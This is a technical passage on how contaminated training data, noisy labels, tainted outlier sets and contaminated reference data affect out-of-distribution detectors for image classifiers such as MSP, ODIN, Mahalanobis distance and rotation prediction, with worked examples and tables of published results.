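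### Contaminated features and clean detectors

Sohn and colleagues tested contamination more directly. They too used one CIFAR-10 class at a time as ID, but they kept the number of training images constant and made 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of them outliers. For a class of 5,000 images, that is 25 to 500 outliers.

A two-stage method first trains a network without labels and then fits a simple one-class detector to its features, whereas the rotation loss combines these steps. On clean data, mean AUROC was 0.868 for the rotation output and 0.893 for a density estimate on the same network's features. Adding extra layers between the features and the rotation output, then discarding them after training, raised it to 0.913.

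The alternative to rotation prediction was contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of one image and different features to different images. Plain contrastive learning scored 0.890 on clean data, and a version that treats rotated copies of an image as separate images scored 0.924.

When the same contaminated images were used for both steps, all the detectors got worse as the share of outliers rose. Sohn and colleagues report the AUROCs only as curves, and describe rotation prediction as slightly more robust than contrastive learning at 5% and 10% outliers. Every detector in this test works on features, so the results don't show how outliers would affect the rotation loss itself if it were used as a score.

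One-class detectors that judge an image by its nearest neighbours in feature space did best on clean data, but at high contamination rates they were less robust than a single Gaussian or a linear boundary. A few training outliers are enough to make a nearest-neighbour detector treat similar images as in-distribution, but they barely affect a Gaussian fitted to thousands of images unless, as with Mahalanobis distance, they form a tight cluster.

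In a second experiment, Sohn and colleagues still trained the network on the contaminated set but fitted the one-class detector to just 50 or 100 clean ID images. Detection with contrastive features then improved as the share of outliers rose, while detection with rotation features still got worse. Contrastive learning pushes different images apart, so a network trained on outliers learns what distinguishes them from ID images. Rotation prediction puts an upright cat and an upright truck into the same category, and training on more trucks only makes the network do this more reliably.

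The two experiments suggest that contamination harms the two methods at different points. For contrastive learning the damage seems to come mainly from fitting the detector to outliers, so a small clean sample repairs it. For rotation prediction some of the damage is already in the features. (An engineer could check 50 images by hand in a few minutes, which makes this one of the cheaper repairs.)

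Both experiments used some outlier supervision. Sohn and colleagues chose the learning rate, the number of extra layers and other settings using 500 ID images and 500 outliers from CIFAR-10, each labelled as ID or outlier. They note that this may violate the assumptions of one-class classification but consider some supervised tuning unavoidable.

### Stopping by loss entropy

Stopping early may help here, as it may for classifiers, but the user has to find the right moment without knowing which images are outliers. *EntropyStop* (2024) uses loss entropy, which measures how evenly the total loss is spread over the training images. If u_i is image i's share of the total loss, the loss entropy is

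H = −Σ_i u_i log u_i.

It is highest when all images have the same loss and falls when a few images account for most of it. For nine ID images and one outlier, the rotation losses might develop as follows:

| Stage of training | Loss of each ID image | Loss of the outlier | Loss entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.30 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| End | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.30 |

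The outlier stands out only in the middle of training, when the entropy is lowest, so stopping then gives the best detector in this example. The calculation needs no labels or separate validation set.

But the entropy depends only on the sizes of the losses, not on which images have them. Suppose that in the middle stage an ID image of an airplane seen from below has the loss of 1.00, and the outlier has a loss of 0.10, like the other eight ID images. The entropy is still 1.73, but the outlier now ties with eight ID images and ranks as more familiar than the airplane, so the AUROC is 0.44. A low entropy therefore indicates a good stopping point only if the hard images are mostly outliers.

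Early stopping may also be unnecessary in short runs. In Wang, Zeng and colleagues' experiments at 10% contamination, AUROC rose and then levelled off, with no marked decline over ten epochs, though each epoch included every transformed version of every image. Sohn and colleagues trained for 2,048 epochs, which gives the network far more time to learn the outliers. The longer training might explain some of the harm to their rotation features, but in this test they varied the contamination rate and not the length of training.

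### Images with no natural orientation

Rotation prediction relies on ID images having a usual orientation. Sohn and colleagues removed this regularity by randomly rotating each CIFAR-10 image before training. The AUROC of rotation features fell to 0.607, even though the training data contained no outliers. Contrastive learning with rotated copies stayed at 0.924, because it only requires telling the copies apart, not identifying which one is upright.

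The same problem arises naturally with the digit 0, which is still a 0 after a quarter-turn. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues used the zeros in SVHN as the ID class, adding transformation prediction to contrastive learning made detection much worse. Partial symmetry also causes trouble. The NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of an 8, which looks the same after flipping, so the best possible prediction is 50% "flipped" and 50% "not flipped". The detector is then inclined to flag an ordinary ID image. Measuring entropy instead of the probability of the correct answer doesn't help, since an even split also has the highest possible entropy for two answers.

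One response is to drop the transformation-prediction task and keep only the contrastive task. At 10% contamination, this raised AUROC on SVHN from 0.901 to 0.917 but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 0.890 to 0.773 and on CIFAR-100 from 0.841 to 0.766. The contrastive task still treated the transformed copies as separate images.

Plain contrastive learning also leaves out the rotated copies, which researchers call shifted augmentations because they no longer look like the original data. It therefore needs no assumption about orientation, but it tends to spread the ID images evenly over the whole feature space, so any outlier lands close to some of them. Small batches reduce this effect, and Sohn and colleagues found that 32 images per batch worked best. With that setting, plain contrastive learning still had a lower AUROC than the version with rotated copies on all five of their clean image benchmarks,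 by about 0.01 to 0.04.

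## Do detectors that use class labels lose more than those that do not?

Class labels in a training set can also be wrong, so a badly assembled set might harm detectors that use them, such as MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, more than detectors that ignore them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran the largest controlled study of this question, training 396 classifiers and applying 20 post-hoc detectors to each. They tested only closed-set label noise, so their results show the effect of wrong labels alone, not of outlier images.

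### 396 classifiers and four kinds of score

The training images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and part of Clothing1M, which all have clean labels as well as labels from people or the web that contain real errors. For CIFAR-10, three crowd workers had labelled each image. A majority vote leaves 9% of the labels wrong, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen worker's answer and 40% for the worst of the three answers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also generated artificial errors at the same rates. For each of the resulting 22 sets of labels, they trained three network designs from three random starts and saved two checkpoints per run.

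The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 with clean labels and with the real label errors. Each value is the median over seven OOD datasets, which include house numbers, textures, satellite images and food. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of the closest training images, whatever their class.

| Detector | Clean labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
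|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.825 |
| ODIN | 0.915 | 0.877 | 0.898 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis, class means | 0.961 | 0.879 | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Nearest neighbours, no classes | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.863 |

For each detector and set of labels, the table shows the best result from 18 classifiers, so two neighbouring cells may come from different network designs or checkpoints. That probably explains why Mahalanobis distance does better with 17% wrong labels than with 9%. Taking the best result also makes detectors whose results vary a lot look better, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector's performance clearly depends on the network design.

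At 40% wrong labels, Mahalanobis distance has lost about 0.09 and nearest neighbours about 0.07, which seems to favour the detector without classes. But MSP has lost 0.09 and ODIN 0.07, so using labels doesn't predict the size of the loss even here. The other training sets favour Mahalanobis distance:

| Training set and share of wrong labels | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
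| CIFAR-10, 40% | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, 26% | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, 40% | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Clothing1M, 38% | −0.12 | −0.12 | +0.04 | 0.00 |

Mahalanobis distance loses less than nearest neighbours on all four rows, including CIFAR-10 (0.07 against 0.08), if one takes the mean over the seven OOD datasets instead of the median. This is despite the nearest-neighbour detector having some advantage, because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose its number of neighbours using images marked as OOD, while their Mahalanobis detector had no settings to tune. So this study gives little reason to think that a detector loses more because it sorts the training features by class.

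The rise on Clothing1M, from 0.871 to 0.910, is probably not due to chance, since the AUROC also rose with both kinds of artificial errors. One possible reason is that a network that fits clean labels very well discards details that don't help distinguish the classes, and a distance-based detector may need those details to recognise an unfamiliar image.

### Mistakes that look like outliers

AUROC is an average over pairs of ID and OOD images, so one can split it exactly according to whether the classifier gets the ID image right. If a is the classifier's accuracy,

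AUROC = a · A_correct + (1 − a) · A_incorrect,

where A_correct compares OOD images with correctly classified ID images, and A_incorrect compares them with misclassified ones. Suppose A_correct is 0.93 and A_incorrect is 0.50. At 95% accuracy the AUROC is 0.909, and at 80% it is 0.844. The detector has lost 0.065 although it separates each group from the OOD images as well as before.

MSP came close to this, with a median A_incorrect of around 0.5 over all 396 classifiers that didn't improve with accuracy. This is probably because a classifier that splits its probability between "cat" and "dog" has a low top probability, just as it may have for a house number. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median A_incorrect of 0.6 or more. Mahalanobis distance with class means was one of them, while nearest neighbours reached at most 0.55. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues saw the same confusion in networks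 pre-trained on ImageNet, where the OOD images showed unfamiliar bird species or aircraft models.

Whether this counts as damage depends on what the detector is for. An engineer who wants to send doubtful images to a person may want MSP to flag a misclassified image of a dog, but that flag counts as an error in the AUROC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that MSP and ODIN were consistently better at separating correct from incorrect classifications than at OOD detection, while Mahalanobis distance was better at OOD detection.

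At the same error rate, artificial label errors spread evenly over the classes generally harmed detection more than human errors did, although accuracy was about the same. The target probabilities derived earlier for softmax confidence suggest why. If 40% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over ten classes, the target for every dog image is 0.60 for "dog" and 0.044 for each other class. Every ID image then has a lower target MSP, which shrinks the gap between ID and OOD images. If the errors mostly swap cats and dogs, the target MSP for ships stays close to 1.

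In that idealised calculation, randomly labelled outliers instead lower the confidence on OOD images. So the MSP results above can't replace a test of open-set contamination, and such contamination might change the AUROC in the opposite direction.

Best-case figures can also understate how much closed-set noise harms detection. With 40% evenly spread errors in CIFAR-10, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' best AUROC for MSP was 0.801, while Wei and colleagues obtained a mean of 0.546. That mean includes an AUROC of 0.281 for images of artificial blobs, which the detector ranked as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 photographs. The test sets differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the choice of checkpoint. Wei and colleagues trained long enough to fit the wrong labels, whereas a search for the best classifier can pick an early checkpoint. Early stopping improved nearly every detector in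 Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' tests.

ODIN gained little from its two extra steps, perturbing the image and temperature scaling. As the share of wrong labels rose, the tuned settings more often left the image unchanged. With evenly spread label errors at rates of 17% and 40%, ODIN's best AUROC equalled MSP's to the last printed digit, as would happen if tuning had also switched off temperature scaling.

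### Features learned from wrong labels

A nearest-neighbour detector uses no labels, yet its AUROC fell on three of the four training sets. Its features come from a classifier trained on the wrong labels. To fit a dog labelled "cat", the network has to move that dog's features towards those of cats, or at least to the "cat" side of a boundary. The clusters of ID features become looser, and more OOD images fall near a training image. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, plotted CIFAR-10 features at increasing rates of artificial label error and found that the clusters became less compact and more mixed. The mean AUROC of their nearest-neighbour detector was 0.931 at 10% wrong labels, 0.923 at 30% and 0.884 at 50%.

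Mahalanobis distance uses labels a second time, to compute the class means, but this second use may do surprisingly little harm. Suppose the features are fixed, K classes are equally large, and a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong, spread evenly. The fitted mean of class k is then

(1 − s)μ_k + s·μ̄, with s = ρK/(K − 1),

where μ_k is the correct class mean and μ̄ is the average of all the class means. With ten classes and 40% errors, s is 0.44, so every class mean moves 44% of the way towards the centre. The shared covariance grows to cover the differences between classes that the means no longer capture. If the labels are completely random (ρ = 0.9 for ten classes), all the means coincide and the detector becomes one Gaussian fitted to the whole training set. That is the version without classes that, as the second section explained, did almost as well as the original on clean data. Outlier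 images are worse for this detector because they stretch the covariance in their own direction, and correcting their labels wouldn't remove them.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues came close to testing this second use of labels. They fitted the Mahalanobis detector once on the training images with noisy labels and once on a smaller validation set with clean labels. The noisy labels gave better detection. But for the CIFAR datasets, the validation set had only 1,000 images, or about ten per class for CIFAR-100, while the training set had 50,000. The test therefore shows that a large, badly labelled sample can beat a small, clean one. To isolate the effect of the labels, one could fit the detector to the same CIFAR-10 training images twice, once with clean labels and once with noisy ones, since each image has both.

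### Correct labels that are too coarse

Detectors that use class labels can also do worse when the labels are correct but coarse. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) built a detector that trains a network by contrastive learning, without class labels, and then measures the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean. To test how much existing detectors depend on detailed labels, they merged neighbouring CIFAR-10 classes into five or two groups and used CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. The label-based detectors got much worse, but merging couldn't affect the *SSD* detector because it doesn't use labels.

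Sehwag and colleagues show the size of the drop only in a graph, and the way they formed the groups may have exaggerated it. If "consecutive classes" refers to the dataset's usual alphabetical order, one of the two groups contained airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer. A network that learns to put all of these together has to ignore differences that most people would consider basic. A natural grouping seems to do less damage. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels for either 100 classes or 20 sensible broad ones, such as flowers and fish:

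| Detector | AUROC, 100 classes | AUROC, 20 broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.799 | 0.805 |
| ODIN | 0.836 | 0.814 |
| Mahalanobis, class means | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.833 | 0.842 |

The broad labels made almost no difference. This comparison doesn't refute the result in *SSD*, because twenty classes are still far more than two and most of these OOD images look nothing like CIFAR-100. But it suggests that the choice of groups matters as much as their number.

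Neither experiment includes outliers in the training set. Wrong labels don't affect a label-free detector because it doesn't use them, but outliers in the training images can still harm it, as the contamination experiment by Sohn and colleagues showed.

### Correcting the loss and the features

Al Azad and Ibrahim tried to repair the features themselves. Their method, NOODLE, starts with a loss correction from research on noisy labels. In one version, the network learns a matrix of confusion rates along with its ordinary weights. If the matrix implies that 30% of cats carry the label "dog", a prediction of 100% cat becomes 70% cat and 30% dog before training compares it with the label. Training then pushes the network less to change its answer when a cat has the wrong label.

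The other part of the method acts on the features. For each training batch, let H be the matrix whose columns are the images' features, and let Q contain K orthonormal directions that capture most of H, where K is usually the number of classes. The method splits H into

H = QQᵀH + R,

and adds λ Σ_j ‖r_j‖ to the loss, where r_j is the column of the residual R for image j and λ is a weight chosen by the user. This pulls most features into K directions while allowing a few images to keep a large residual. After training, the detector scores a new image by its distance to its neighbours among the training features, or by Mahalanobis distance.

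The table gives the FPR95 averaged over six OOD datasets, and lower is better. "Loss correction only" is the version with the confusion matrix, and the last column shows the best variant of the full method.

| Training set | Nearest neighbours, no correction | Loss correction only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean labels | 21.1% | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% artificial errors | 49.7% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
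| CIFAR-10, 40% human errors | 32.5% | 36.3% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% human errors | 43.2% | 49.5% | 36.5% |

With artificial errors, loss correction accounts for most of the improvement. With human errors, its effect depends on the training set. On the two sets with 40% wrong labels, loss correction alone makes detection worse, but the full method improves it. On the other four CIFAR-10 label sets with human errors, which have fewer wrong labels, loss correction alone helps. With 17% wrong labels, for example, it lowers FPR95 from 35.5% to 24.7%. The difference may be because a confusion matrix describes errors that depend only on the class, as the artificial errors do, while people tend to mislabel particular images that are hard to recognise. This mismatch may matter more when there are many errors.

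Al Azad and Ibrahim report that their method reduces FPR95 by 9.5% on the worst CIFAR-10 labels. This is a relative reduction, from 30.9% for the best competing detector to 27.9%, or about three percentage points. The method has a lower FPR95 than ordinary nearest neighbours on both clean labels and labels with 40% human errors, but the errors raise its FPR95 more, by 13.5 points compared with 11.4.

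Some noisy-label methods improve the classifier but make the detector much worse. Compared with ordinary training on the worst CIFAR-10 labels, Co-teaching, in which two networks select training images for each other, raised accuracy from 80.8% to 86.3% but lowered the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score from 0.929 to 0.607. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that high accuracy didn't ensure reliable OOD detection in a broader benchmark of such methods, because misclassified ID images with low confidence overlapped with OOD images in both scores and features.

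### Separating labels from everything else

The fairest way to compare scores is to apply them to one trained network. According to the appendix of their paper, Al Azad and Ibrahim did this for the post-hoc detectors in their CIFAR-10 tests with human errors:

| Score on the same network | AUROC, clean labels | AUROC, 40% wrong | FPR95, clean labels | FPR95, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.901 | 0.855 | 56.4% | 60.2% |
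| ODIN | 0.925 | 0.867 | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.958 | 0.929 | 21.1% | 32.5% |

Nearest neighbours lost the least AUROC, but MSP's FPR95 worsened the least, though it was much worse to begin with. The table omits Mahalanobis distance. The main text gives it an AUROC of 0.806 on the worst labels, while the appendix gives 0.893 and lists the same six results for both 9% and 40% wrong labels. At least some of these figures must be mistakes, so they can't show whether using class means makes a detector more fragile.

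Even with a shared network, these scores differ in more than their use of labels. Nearest neighbours and MSP measure different things, and both depend on features that the network learned from labels. Finding out what labels contribute requires training networks with and without them, which usually changes the training objective as well. *SSD* made such a comparison using Mahalanobis distance on clean data. Contrastive features learned without labels outperformed those of an ordinary classifier on 13 of 18 dataset pairs, tied on two and did worse on three. (This count leaves out ImageNet, for which two tables in the paper seem to swap the columns.) That could mean labels are unnecessary, or simply that contrastive learning produces better features for measuring distance. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that the training recipe alone can change OOD detection considerably when the network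 design and training data stay the same.

A variant in *SSD* comes closer to changing only the labels. It keeps contrastive learning but treats images with the same class label as matching, as well as altered versions of one image:

| Training set and OOD images | Contrastive, no labels | Contrastive, with labels | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.934 | 0.906 |
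| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.696 | 0.710 | 0.553 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.945 |
| STL-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.948 | 0.924 | 0.840 |

With the same objective, labels improved detection on the two CIFAR datasets. They slightly worsened it on STL-10, which has the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10 but only 5,000 labelled training images. The large gap in the second row between contrastive learning and the classifier therefore comes mostly from the objective. Sehwag and colleagues trained only on clean data, so repeating this comparison with a contaminated training set would test the effect of labels much better than anything above.

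### The four detectors on one contaminated set

No published study appears to have run MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and rotation prediction on the same training sets with outliers in them. On clean data, *SSD* does report results for all four, and they show how much the ranking can change before contamination enters:

| Training set and OOD images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Rotation, no labels |
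|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.959 | 0.964 | 0.994 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.789 | 0.609 | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.553 | 0.501 |

Rotation prediction nearly matches Mahalanobis distance on house numbers but is at chance when CIFAR-10 images are the outliers for CIFAR-100. A detector that starts at 0.501 has almost no performance to lose, so a comparison of losses would have to use dataset pairs on which all four detectors work before outliers enter the training data.

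*Neural Relation Graph* (2023) comes closest to the missing experiment. It trained a Vision Transformer from scratch on data that included outliers with random labels, then used the trained network to look for those outliers. MSP did poorly, which fits the idea that networks memorise fixed random labels. But the network could have memorised these outliers' labels during training, and new outliers might score differently. The paper left out Mahalanobis distance because that detector requires clean training data. One can still compute the distance on a contaminated set, but how badly it then performs remains unmeasured.

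A direct test would keep the contaminated images fixed and change only the outliers' labels, from random classes to one shared class. The results of the rotation detector, which uses no labels, would then vary only randomly between runs, while any change beyond that in MSP, ODIN or Mahalanobis distance would come from the labels. A run without outliers would show how much each detector loses from the images themselves.

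## What if the outlier examples, the threshold data or the test set are contaminated?

A detector also depends on data outside the classifier's ordinary training data. ODIN, the original Mahalanobis detector and outlier exposure use examples marked as outliers. Mistakes in these examples can't harm MSP or a label-free rotation detector, which don't use them. But every detector needs a threshold, and measuring its performance requires a test set.

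### Tuning on the wrong examples

Suppose an engineer tunes ODIN by comparing images marked ID with house numbers marked OOD, but 10% of the images marked ID are actually house numbers. Even a perfect detector can rank these mislabelled images against the correctly labelled house numbers no better than chance, so its measured AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

In general, let a be the share of OOD images on the ID side and b the share of ID images on the OOD side. If these misplaced images are typical of their kind, a detector with a true AUROC of A has a measured AUROC of

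A_measured = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5).

The formula shrinks the differences between settings but does not change how the settings rank. At a = 0.1 and b = 0, a true difference of 0.020 becomes 0.018, so an engineer who compares AUROCs will still tend to choose the best settings.

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings by FPR95, and contamination can change which setting scores best on that measure. If 10% of the images marked ID are house numbers, a perfect detector has to accept all the genuine ID images and half of those house numbers to reach 95% acceptance, so its measured FPR95 is 50% instead of 0. Suppose that with a small η, the detector accepts 5% of house numbers when it accepts 95% of genuine ID images, but 68% when it accepts 98%. With a large η, it accepts 20% of house numbers at the 95% level, but it accepts every genuine ID image by the time it accepts half of the house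 numbers. On clean data, the small η has the lower FPR95. On the contaminated data, its FPR95 is 68%, since 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95, and the large η has the lower value, 50%.

AUROC can also mislead if the outliers on the ID side are of a different kind, such as kitchens. The measured AUROC is then 0.9A + 0.1B, where B is the probability that a house number gets a more OOD-like score than a kitchen. A setting that gives kitchens less OOD-like scores raises B. A setting with A = 0.94 and B = 0.60 would have a measured AUROC of 0.906 and rank above one with A = 0.96 and B = 0.30, whose measured AUROC would be 0.894.

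Mislabelled examples can also change how the Mahalanobis detector's logistic regression ranks images. If 1,000 house numbers are labelled "OOD" and another 100 are labelled "ID", the correct probability of "OOD" for a house number is 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. That is still well above the value for a genuine ID image, so a flexible model would rank images as before. But logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the layers' distances as its log-odds. This sum keeps growing with distance, while the correct log-odds now stop at log 10 ≈ 2.3. Fitting the model to these labels therefore shrinks the weights, and if some layers' weights shrink more than others, the ranking changes.

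### Outlier exposure with ID images among the outliers

*AP-OOD* (2026) explains that it is hard to find training outliers that fully represent those met later, so outlier exposure uses a large and varied collection instead. Such a collection is hard to check by hand and may contain ID images. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024) studied the effect of these images in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*.

Outlier exposure applies the loss −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x) to each auxiliary image. The derivative of this loss with respect to logit k is p_k(x) − 1/K, so the gradient is largest for images that the network classifies confidently. With ten classes, the derivative for the top logit is 0.30 for an outlier with a top probability of 0.40, and 0.89 for a cat in the auxiliary set with a top probability of 0.99. The loss therefore pushes the network's output for the cat towards equal probabilities almost three times as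 strongly, while the labelled cats in the training set push it the other way.

Fukuda and Aizawa's remedy starts from the series

−log p = Σ_{n≥1} (1 − p)ⁿ / n

and keeps only the first t terms. (The printed formula divides by n! instead of n, presumably by mistake, because that series adds up to e^(1−p) − 1.) In the full loss, every class contributes an equal upward push on its own probability, however small that probability is. Cutting the series off multiplies the push by 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. At t = 30, a class with a probability of 0.05 keeps 79% of its push, but a class with a probability of 0.0001 keeps only 0.3%. A confidently classified cat has tiny probabilities for every other class, so the loss leaves it almost alone. An outlier whose probability is spread over several classes still gets most of the push.

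The best t depends on the number of classes. With 100 classes, equal probabilities are 0.01 each, and a class with that probability keeps 26% of its push at t = 30 and 95% at t = 300. This fits the experiments, where the best t was 20 to 30 for CIFAR-10 and 300, the largest value tried, for CIFAR-100. Fukuda and Aizawa chose t by FPR95 on validation data, which again requires knowing which images are outliers.

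They split CIFAR's training images into 25,000 labelled ones and 25,000 to mix into the auxiliary set. They also tested WOODS, a 2022 method that treats learning from such mixtures as a constrained optimisation problem. All methods used the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. The table gives the mean FPR95 over six OOD test sets:

| ID images in the auxiliary set | Outlier exposure | WOODS | Taylor version |
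|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 16.8% | 11.9% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 95% | 28.1% | 17.8% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 50.1% | 47.8% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 57.8% | 48.0% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 78.0% | 59.9% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 95% | 82.3% | 65.9% | 61.3% |

Without auxiliary images, FPR95 was 33.4% on CIFAR-10 and 74.7% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary outlier exposure thus tolerates a fair amount of contamination on CIFAR-10, where even an auxiliary set with 95% ID images was better than none. On CIFAR-100, auxiliary sets with 90% or more ID images made detection worse than no outlier exposure. The Taylor version also did better on CIFAR-100 when the auxiliary set was clean, so part of its advantage is unrelated to contamination.

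The shortened loss doesn't distinguish a confidently classified cat from a confidently classified outlier, so it also ignores the outliers that a detector most needs to learn about. Fukuda and Aizawa suspect a similar conflict in their tests with DivOE, a method that generates harder outliers. On CIFAR-100 with 50% ID images, adding DivOE raised FPR95 from 45.5% to 47.6% for the Taylor version and from 54.6% to 56.9% for ordinary outlier exposure.

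Outlier exposure can make a classifier less accurate even when the auxiliary set is clean. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of the known classes taken under different conditions. Such images don't closely resemble either the original training images or the auxiliary outliers, and the network has learned to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs.

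### Learning from unlabelled mixtures

Some methods are designed for an auxiliary set that mixes ID and OOD images. An engineer can collect such a set from the images a deployed classifier receives, without sorting them. Like a contaminated training set, it contains a share π of outliers, but the engineer now also has a separate set of labelled ID images for comparison.

*LoD* relies on outliers having lower losses than ID images when the whole mixture carries the extra label K + 1, as described earlier. Geng and colleagues average each image's loss over 100 epochs and split the averages into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They treat the low-loss group as outliers and train a detector to separate it from the labelled ID images.

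Each training batch contains three labelled images for every unlabelled one. If every image counts equally and π = 0.1, 0.9 of every 3.9 ID images have label K + 1. The target probability of that label for a typical ID image is therefore 0.23, and the loss on an ID image in the mixture is 1.47. With equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled images, the loss would be 0.75, closer to the outliers' loss of almost zero. Consistent with this, Geng and colleagues found that a higher ratio of labelled to unlabelled images improved detection.

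K-means needs no threshold, but it always returns two groups, so it would mark some ID images as outliers even if the mixture contained no outliers. These would probably be the images easiest to confuse with class K + 1. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sorts unlabelled images into three groups instead of two, to make the ID and OOD groups more reliable.

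Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, use gradients instead of losses. They train a classifier on the labelled ID images and average the gradients of its loss over them. For each image in the mixture, they compute the gradient as if the predicted class were correct, then take the median of each coordinate across the mixture. The more outliers the mixture contains, the farther this median lies from the ID average. The algorithm repeatedly removes the k images whose individual removal would bring the median closest to the ID average, and stops when no removal makes much difference. The removed images become the outliers for training a detector.

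The median protects the estimate from extreme values, but it doesn't reflect how extreme they are. Within one coordinate, removing any value above the median moves the median by the same amount, whether that value is slightly larger or a thousand times larger. The algorithm can therefore recognise an outlier only by combining many coordinates. In a two-dimensional demonstration by Abbas and colleagues, the error rate was 12.5% even though the outliers lay more than 36 standard deviations from the nearest ID class.

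Their theorem concerns an ideal filter that keeps exactly as many images as the mixture has ID images. For a large mixture, this filter discards at most roughly π/(1 − π) of the ID images, which is 11% at π = 0.1 but 100% at π = 0.5, the value in their main experiments. The bound doesn't depend on the median either. Each outlier kept displaces one ID image, so any filter that keeps this number of images satisfies the bound, including one that chooses at random.

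The evidence for both methods is therefore experimental. These are mean FPR95s over the same five OOD test sets, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set. SAL, a 2024 method, filters the mixture with an OOD score before training a detector.

| Method | 10% outliers in the mixture | 50% outliers | 90% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 18.9% | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| WOODS | 7.8% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| *Medix* | – | 5.4% | – |
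| SAL | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| *LoD* | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

These results look far better than those of the Taylor version, but the tests were much easier. The outliers in each mixture came from the same dataset as the test outliers, so a detector tested on house numbers had trained on house numbers, whereas Fukuda and Aizawa's auxiliary images came from a general collection. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a fair test must not draw auxiliary outliers from the datasets used for evaluation. Geng and colleagues would answer that images collected during deployment show which outliers to expect. That is reasonable if the outliers stay the same, but the tests give little evidence of how well a detector handles new kinds.

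Geng and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the outliers were other classes from the same dataset. With 10% outliers in the mixture, *LoD* had an FPR95 of 2.6% on CIFAR-10 but 47.6% on TinyImageNet.

Both methods rely on clean labelled ID images. If house numbers made up 10% of the labelled set as well as 10% of the mixture, the two sets would have the same distribution of images. In *LoD*, house numbers and cats would then carry the label K + 1 equally often, so the outliers could no longer be identified by their losses.

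### A threshold from contaminated reference data

An engineer usually sets the threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of a reference set of ID images. Suppose the target is 5%, but 3% of the reference set are outliers with extreme scores. These outliers account for three of the five percentage points, so the detector flags only 2/97, or about 2.1%, of ID images. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the stricter threshold lets more OOD images pass. If ID scores follow a standard normal distribution and new OOD images score two standard deviations higher on average, the share of OOD images that the detector catches falls from 64% to 48%.

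Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analyse this effect for conformal outlier detection, which turns any score into a p-value. If a high score means OOD and the reference set has n images, the p-value of a new image is

(1 + number of reference images that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The detector flags an image if its p-value is at most α. If the reference images are clean, drawn independently from the ID distribution, and separate from the training data, the detector flags a new ID image with probability at most α.

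Now let the reference set contain n₀ ID images and n₁ outliers, and let F be the expected share of these outliers that score no higher than the threshold. Bashari and colleagues prove that the probability of flagging a new ID image is at most

α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] · (1 − α − F).

With 970 ID images, 30 outliers and α = 0.05, this gives a false-alarm rate of 2.1% if all the outliers score above the threshold (F = 0), as in the example. The rate stays below α whenever F < 1 − α. At α = 0.05, this means that more than 5% of the reference outliers score above the threshold, which is true of any detector that flags outliers at a higher rate than the 5% intended for ID images.

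Bashari and colleagues exclude adversarial outliers, which someone has chosen to look familiar. These would have a fairly mild effect on the false-alarm rate. With F = 1, the bound in the example rises to 5.15%. Even at a contamination rate of 24%, it would be only about 6.6%, because planting low-scoring outliers can at most enlarge the reference set, which raises the number of ID images allowed above the threshold.

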